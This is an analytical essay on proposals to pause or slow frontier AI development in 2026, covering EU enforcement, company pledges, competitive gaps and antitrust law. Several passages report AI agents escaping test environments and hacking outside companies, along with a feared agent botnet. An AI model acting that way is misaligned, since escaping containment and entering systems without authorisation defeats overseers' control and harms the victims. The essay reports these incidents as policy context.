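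The European Commission has had stronger powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The case may end if the provider offers commitments and the Commission accepts them. On 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. An investigation would still be several steps away from a restriction.

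A restriction on Anthropic and OpenAI would hurt two leading developers and help companies that could still sell in Europe. One beneficiary could be Mistral, the leading European developer, which came last for safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that the institute's method penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers decide for themselves which safety controls to build in. If so, a regulator that chose its targets by such an index would punish developers for releasing open weights. But stopping Anthropic and OpenAI could send customers to a less careful company if the index is right.

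### When one failed test stops several companies

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), designed a pause that begins with one developer and spreads. It has five steps.

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
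4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only once it reaches certain safety thresholds.

Without the third step, a company that tested thoroughly would lose time to companies that tested badly or not at all. Spreading the pause removes that penalty, but a leader that feared a rival might report a failed test to stop the rival as well. Followers could also have to stop because of a capability they were nowhere near building, if the scheme defines related work broadly.

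Alaga and Schuett consider four ways of running the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another in advance to pause, or appoint a single auditor for all their models. Governments could also make both the tests and the pauses compulsory. A shared auditor or a legal duty makes it harder for a developer to choose tests that it will pass, or to time a failure to its advantage. An agreement among competitors to stop work may break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett consider a major obstacle.

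### Companies' promises to stop

Companies mostly adopted the second step, as a promise about their own conduct. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an early and unusual version, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more specific and committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models' capabilities required. OpenAI adopted a policy with a similar stopping point that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

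A unilateral promise restricts only the company that makes it, so it can't raise rivals' costs. It is fairly good evidence of sincerity as long as the company keeps it when that becomes expensive. But the company also writes the thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them, and can change the policy. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not have helped anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

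In the remaining option, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", a developer that is ahead uses its advantage for safety work but stops before it falls behind. This needs no agreement or regulator, but it lasts only as long as the lead, and every company has to race to get one. The alternative he gives is to drop out and let others pass, which leaves those others as dangerous as before. Kaplan's explanation is therefore reasonable up to a point, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and received credit for it. If Karpf is right that the company is now winning the race, it already meets half of its new condition for a delay.

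The change also affects how to read Anthropic's later proposals. In February the company gave up a restriction that would have held back only itself, and in September Amodei asked for a slowdown that would also bind its rivals. A sincere company that had learned it could not stop alone would do this, and so would a company that wanted to slow its competitors. If Anthropic had kept its earlier promise until doing so put it at a disadvantage, that could have helped to show which explanation was right.

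### Should anyone single out Anthropic?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to amass power. The published text contains no call for a pause or a law. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attributes to the statement a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which is not in the published version.

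It was organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark and the founder of PauseAI signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

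Some of these people have businesses that might benefit from a weaker Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, now runs River AI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Their interests deserve the same scrutiny as Musk's did in 2023. But those interests can't explain why mathematicians and novelists signed, and the statement imposes no rule, so it can't by itself take customers away from anyone.

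The charge about self-improvement rests partly on Anthropic's own documents. The Future of Life Institute cites the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that its model Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code and that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The institute adds that METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's development. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes a disconnect between this work and the company's safety branding.

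The lobbying charge depends more on interpretation. It refers partly to a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft translated the company's published ideas for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept.

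Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and makes others compete on safety too. The spokesperson was responding to general criticism of Anthropic's safety culture, not specifically to the statement. The reply doesn't explain why a company that considers self-improvement so dangerous should be among the first to pursue it.

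The best argument for pausing a single developer is that the pause can depend on what that developer has done. A company that has broken a promise or lost control of an AI agent has to stop, while a small developer that has done neither can continue without a licence or a compliance department. If the paused company is a leader, the pause can hardly protect it from competitors. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing AI self-improvement immediately and then push for a law requiring its competitors to do the same.

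But if the law never passes, the competitors gain, and they may be no safer. The institute's index, published in July, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. Four months later Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies over self-improvement. These judgements are compatible, because a company can have better safety practices than its rivals and still be doing the most dangerous work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. The case for singling out Anthropic depends heavily on whether they are right.

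Pausing only one developer can increase the danger, as a hypothetical example from Carlsmith shows. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one developer builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Stopping only the more careful developer raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent, while stopping both lowers it to 10. Carlsmith's example concerns two countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Pausing one developer helps if it is the more dangerous one, or if its example or the threat of similar treatment makes the other slow down too.

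Governments can also choose their targets for bad reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its public positions might bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, but Anthropic had already experienced one of these. Early in 2026 the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, labelling the company a supply chain risk. Its rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic has been fighting the label in court.

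The Italian authority, by contrast, named specific defects and told OpenAI what it had to change, and the service returned within a month. A safety order could work the same way, with published criteria that apply to every developer and a court that can review the evidence. It would be harder to write than the Italian order, because a company can add an age check in weeks, but nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a self-improving system is under control.

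## How a slowdown changes the gap between leaders and followers

A slowdown widens the gap between two developers if it slows the follower more than the leader, and narrows the gap if it slows the leader more. The claim that a pause entrenches incumbents is therefore true of only some pauses. The size of a rule's effect also depends on how far behind the followers are when it begins.

### How far behind the followers are

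Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

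Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Its lag grew by 29 days over the next 29 days simply because time passed. A lag counted in days would also grow during a pause in which nobody improved anything, so it is a poor measure of what a pause does, and a gap in capability is more useful.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It also found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025 it had put the average gap at three months, or about 7 points. The averages in months and in points don't convert directly into each other, since four months at 14 points a year is less than 5 points.

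How far open models lag behind the leaders depends on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare their models for public test questions.

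The gap in cybersecurity matters more than the gap in most subjects, because cybersecurity is among the main reasons for wanting a slowdown. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a similar lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

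The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is from December and reports that the gap has "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi did about as well at hacking as a model Anthropic had released in June. Three months is therefore too short an estimate of the lag in cybersecurity, though it is a fair figure for the smallest current lag in general ability.

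### One example under four rules

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. The leader starts at 174 points, the record that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A closed rival is one month behind, at 172.8, and an open-weight follower is three months behind, at 170.5. Without a slowdown, all three improve at the usual 14 points a year, or a little under 1.2 points a month.

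If anything, a month overstates how far a closed rival lags behind the leader. In June 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's best scored 161.7, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress.

For most rules, one formula gives the follower's gap after a slowdown:

gap = d + (v_L − v_F) × T

Here d is the starting gap in months of normal progress, T is the length of the slowdown in months, and v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leader and the follower as fractions of normal. If the result is negative, the follower has overtaken the leader. If there is a ceiling, the calculation also needs a rule that a follower stops when it reaches the ceiling.

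The table gives each developer's score after six months.

| Rule | Leader | Closed rival | Open-weight follower | Follower's position relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 181.0 | 179.8 | 177.5 | 3 months behind (3.5 points) |
| Nobody may exceed the leader's present level | 174.0 | 174.0 | 174.0 | Level |
| Only the leader stops | 174.0 | 179.8 | 177.5 | 3 months ahead (3.5 points) |
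| Leader and rival, above a threshold, go at half speed; follower is free | 177.5 | 176.3 | 177.5 | Level |
| Everyone needs an approval that only the leader and rival can afford | 181.0 | 179.8 | 170.5 | 9 months behind (10.5 points) |

If a pause caps capabilities at the leader's level, the rival catches up after one month and the follower after three. A two-month pause would therefore leave the follower a month behind. In cybersecurity, where the lag may be seven months, even a six-month pause would leave a one-month gap.

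This result depends on letting followers improve up to the ceiling. If every developer had to stop where it stood, the follower would remain 3.5 points behind for as long as the rule lasted. The same would happen if the government set the ceiling at 170.5 but let the leader keep selling its existing model. People could call any of these rules a freeze, including the one that lets followers catch up.

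If only the leader has to halt, the rival takes first place after one month, and the follower passes the former leader after three. The rival gains most, finishing nearly 6 points ahead of the former leader. A complaint that this rule "entrenches incumbents" would make sense only if it referred to the rival, which may well be a large incumbent too.

If a threshold holds the leader and the rival to half speed but exempts the follower, the follower passes the rival after four months and draws level with the leader after six. If the threshold instead applied to anyone who reached 174 points, the follower would have to slow down after three months and would end the period 1.75 points behind the leader. If it covered all three from the start, the gap would stay at 3.5 points.

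**If only the largest companies can afford approval**, the follower's gap triples from three months to nine, because it cannot release anything better than the model it already has. The rival can pay, so it stays one month behind the leader. The rule therefore protects these two companies from everyone else, but not from each other. If only the leader could pay, the rival would fall seven months behind as well. This is the clearest case of entrenchment among the four, and it involves no slowdown at the frontier.

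The index is less precise than the decimals in the table suggest. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 3 points either way for a recent leading model, so a gap of 3.5 points is hard to distinguish from a somewhat larger or smaller one. Recently, the record also rose at about twice the usual rate, from 162.5 in June to 174 in November. At that rate, a three-month gap equals about 7 points. If followers sped up as well, the direction of each result would stay the same.

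### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that each developer's speed is independent of the others', but followers learn from leaders. They can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, and they also learn what is possible from seeing that a better model exists. Suppose half of the follower's speed came from copying and disappeared once there was nobody ahead to copy. Under the half-speed rule, the follower would still catch up after six months, but it would then slow to half speed and stay level with the leader instead of overtaking it.

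How much followers depend on copying leaders is uncertain. *GLM-5.3*, from Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, gives as its simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading American ones that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work and has built this line of models for longer than almost anyone else. If that is right, followers would still advance at much of their current speed after catching up, and a leader that stopped alone could not count on staying ahead.

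Leaders may also have better models than the ones they sell. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in question earlier with private models. Suppose the leader in the example has finished an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one. If the ceiling applies only to public models, all three developers sell equally good products for the last three months of the pause. When the pause ends, the leader releases the stronger model and the old gap of 3.5 points returns immediately. Its researchers could also have used that model in the meantime to prepare the next one. A ceiling on releases would therefore hide part of the leader's advantage, and regulators would need to inspect models in internal use to remove it.

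The leader still earns revenue during a pause, but may lose some of it to followers. Interconnects observes that many customers still pay for the most intelligent model, while costs fall enormously once an open model can do a given task. Closed developers stay ahead by making models that can do new, more valuable tasks. A ceiling would stop this, and the open-weight follower could then compete for the same customers on price. Mozilla found an open model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on another index, at 30 percent of the price.

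Earlier models show how quickly followers can catch up with a fixed level of performance. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by December the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched it, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a composite measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. An August 2025 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A year-long cap on capabilities could therefore let customers run something close to the leader's product on their own machines.

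But a leader has advantages that a test of its model doesn't measure. Its customers may have signed contracts with it or built software around its product, and it could save money on training while they continue to pay. It also learns from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies a technical area in which closed developers can dominate open-weight models, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. If a pause left the leader with most of the users, the leader could emerge better prepared than a follower whose model had the same test score.

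Chips have a similar effect. The example holds everyone's speed constant after the pause, but a rich company could keep buying processors while it waits. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a company would be adding capacity about 60 percent faster after six months than at the start. Unless the rule also limited purchases, the leader could use the new machines for a much larger training run once the pause ended. A follower that couldn't afford as many machines would lose some of the ground it had gained.

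Followers are already short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its capacity. Open weights partly get around this problem, since other organisations can run the model on their own computers. They help a follower reach customers, but not train its next model.

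Finally, a national rule doesn't bind foreign developers unless their countries join it. An American ceiling would affect them much as a halt for the leader alone affects its competitors. If the follower in the example were Chinese and free of the rule, it would reach the American level after three months and be 3.5 points ahead after six. American open-weight developers would do worse than Chinese ones. Amazon, for example, would have to obey the rule and, on Raschka's figures, starts about three months behind Moonshot.

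Something like this may already be happening without a law. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks, while Chinese ones pressed ahead and trained open-weight models for cyber tasks. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But that is one test, and Barry's broader comparison still puts the model half a year behind. Z.ai also took precautions, at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

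### The argument that a freeze favours large companies

Three days after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, suggested several ways the largest companies could benefit from a slowdown. The suggestions, reprinted by EconoTimes in *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, do not all assume the same rules.

The first is that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The part about standards assumes the fourth rule in the example, the approval that only the largest companies can afford. The leaders gain in this way only if the standards set followers back more than they set back the leaders. This doesn't require a slowdown, and the leaders would gain less if they had to slow down too.

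Another argument is that a pause would let companies recover the enormous sums they have spent on their models and concentrate on profit. This assumes that followers stop too, each at its own level. If followers were allowed to catch up to a ceiling, the leader in the example would have only three months before an open-weight model matched its own, and the closed rival would catch up two months before that. The argument is much stronger when combined with the first, because costly standards or a chip shortage would hold competitors back while the leaders recovered their costs.

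The article also suggests that a slowdown could put off stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban artificial superintelligence. None of the four rules covers this comparison between two restrictions. A leader could lose some of its lead under a mild slowdown and still prefer it to a ban. That preference would be evidence of a selfish motive, but it would not show that the slowdown increased the leader's market share.

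Last, the article suggests that a pause would give companies a convenient excuse for a plateau in their models' performance, at a time when good training data and data centres were hard to obtain. But less than two months after the article appeared, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, which counts against this suggestion.

The contrary argument is that the leaders give up most, because a ceiling denies them the future models their investors are betting on and lets others reach the present level. This holds only under the first rule in the example, or under the third if followers are left free. It fails if each developer has to stop where it is, and fails badly under the costly approval. The Conversation's article similarly notes that companies hesitate to limit their models for fear of losing ground to competitors. That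 fear applies under the second rule, in which one company stops and the others continue.

Amodei's proposal combines several of these assumptions. As Cheng (2026) summarizes it in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. The gaps between companies that slowed equally would stay the same. A Chinese follower's gap would depend on the chip restrictions that go with the plan. If American companies went at half speed and a chip shortage held the follower to a quarter of its normal speed, its gap would grow from three months to four and a half over half a year. If the follower managed three-quarters of its normal speed, the gap would shrink to one and a half months.

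The evidence on which is more likely is mixed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, so American leaders have much more room to keep advancing under a limit. Yet Moonshot got within about three months of them. A shortage of chips has not yet kept the best Chinese developer far behind, though tighter restrictions, or less access to better models to learn from, could change that.

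## Agreements among leading developers to slow down

A rule that holds the leading developers to half speed needs someone to set the speed and someone to check that they keep to it. In 2026 several of those developers asked governments for such a rule, or offered to agree on a common speed among themselves. Earlier critics mostly suspected that the leaders wanted protection from newcomers. An agreement among the leaders also raises the suspicion that they are forming a cartel, in which rivals profit by competing less with each other.

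### The proposals of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", though the company did not promise to stop.

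On 28 July employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. It was easier to endorse than the 2023 letter because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down and left open whether anyone should use it.

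Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he writes, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

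The claim about speed has some support from outside Anthropic. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, though Anthropic concedes that such trends may flatten. The botnet forecast is Amodei's own estimate, and anyone can check it by September 2027. He has stronger evidence that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident.

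Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He wants each frontier developer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. The other two steps in his plan are common limits on speed among developers in democratic countries and an attempt at a wider international agreement. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

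On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
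- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

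In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far and how fast AI may take over its own improvement, and pace frontier progress more generally. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

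| Proposal | What companies have taken on | What still needs an agreement or a law |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Government help with tools for slowing down |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic committed itself and has let them in | A duty on every frontier developer |
| Common limits on speed, September | Nothing | An agreement among companies, with government support |
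| Coordination with authoritarian states, September | Nothing, since only governments can do it | An international agreement |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies promised controls, audits and board oversight | Any legal penalty for breaking the promise |
| Five principles, November | Anthropic reports voluntary first steps | Legislation, including the 60-to-90-day wait |

Coordination between countries has advanced least. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down such calls despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomed one result of that diplomacy, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development.

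### The problem with competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A coordinated pause is formally an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products, so Felstead thinks a court might condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer.

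The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure environment, as Fortune reported. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove an agreement in court.

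Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by members before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition serves the public. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different, because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

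Fear of such litigation may already affect safety work. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, possibly to avoid regulators' attention. He also thinks OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful project and start assisting it could count as an illegal agreement once the other project accepted the help.

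Litigation over the slowdown itself began within a week of Amodei's September essay. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. The subscribers say that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

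The case looks weak so far. An executive can praise a rival's essay without agreeing to do anything, and since the Supreme Court's *Twombly* decision of 2007, American courts have required more than parallel behaviour as evidence of a conspiracy. A signed agreement to limit speed would give the same plaintiffs much better evidence.

The wording of European law fits this case even better, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits, among others, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But Article 101 also allows an exemption that the American per se rule lacks. To qualify, an agreement must promote technical or economic progress,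 give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave a substantial amount of competition in place. The Commission applied this exemption in 1999 when it let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the benefit to the environment.

An AI slowdown resembles the washing-machine agreement if it reduces danger, since customers would be among the people it protected, but it resembles the exhaust agreement if it mainly spares the companies the expense of competing. The last condition for an exemption would be hard to meet in either case, because a slowdown works best when every leading developer joins. Companies also have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, is an early treatment of these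 problems that concentrates on EU law and looks for forms of safety cooperation compatible with it.

### What a government could change

Felstead argues that a statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would largely remove the American antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of and tolerated their scheme to support prices. The White House Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Trump's signature probably wouldn't protect them if they also used those meetings to limit output.

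Congress could also create an antitrust exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions demonstrably linked to a specific danger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also points to a 2015 law that gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular proposal.

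The companies' requests vary in breadth. Amodei asked the government to mediate or at least allow discussions between companies, with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not cover a binding limit on output. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Earlier in 2026, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration had dismissed the bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

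Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said much the same in September, when he warned that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson stressed that this was a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He does not oppose all guidance on cooperation, and he dissented in December 2024 when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

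The two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing those guidelines in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told them that cooperation in AI can strengthen competition. It wants enforcers to ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint safety testing should pass that test easily, but a coordinated slowdown would struggle to, because it deliberately holds back innovation.

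American law is much more lenient toward companies that jointly ask the government for a restriction. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a joint campaign by railways for laws that would hurt their competitors in trucking, even if the railways wanted to destroy those competitors. AI companies can therefore lobby together for a slowdown that they might not be able to arrange privately. The subscribers suing them don't object to requests for regulation or for an exemption. A statute would solve the companies' legal problem, but it could still be a product of regulatory capture, and antitrust law offers little protection against that.

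### Objections to Amodei's plan

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had already quarrelled with Anthropic in 2025, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. The 60-to-90-day wait would fall almost entirely on Anthropic and its closest rivals, because small developers don't have a much stronger model to use in building its successor. Large companies can more easily afford risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, so those requirements could protect the leaders if the law also covered smaller developers.

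Sacks could make a better argument for suspicion without referring to small developers. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If they all slowed equally, each could keep its customers and delay some spending on new models, so even a company with no interest in safety might like the arrangement. Customers would wait longer for better models.

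Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is sincere. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which the company asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits, so its interest in the subject is not new. But it was asking then for guidance on cooperation, which is much less than a shared limit on the pace of development.

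The terms that companies accept would be more informative. A cartel benefits from secrecy, vague triggers and a long duration, and would also want to limit spending and price cuts. A company worried about catastrophe should be able to accept Felstead's conditions of a specific danger, public terms, a time limit and outside review. The reported request for a broad exemption counts somewhat against the companies, although cautious lawyers might ask for one because of the risk of triple damages.

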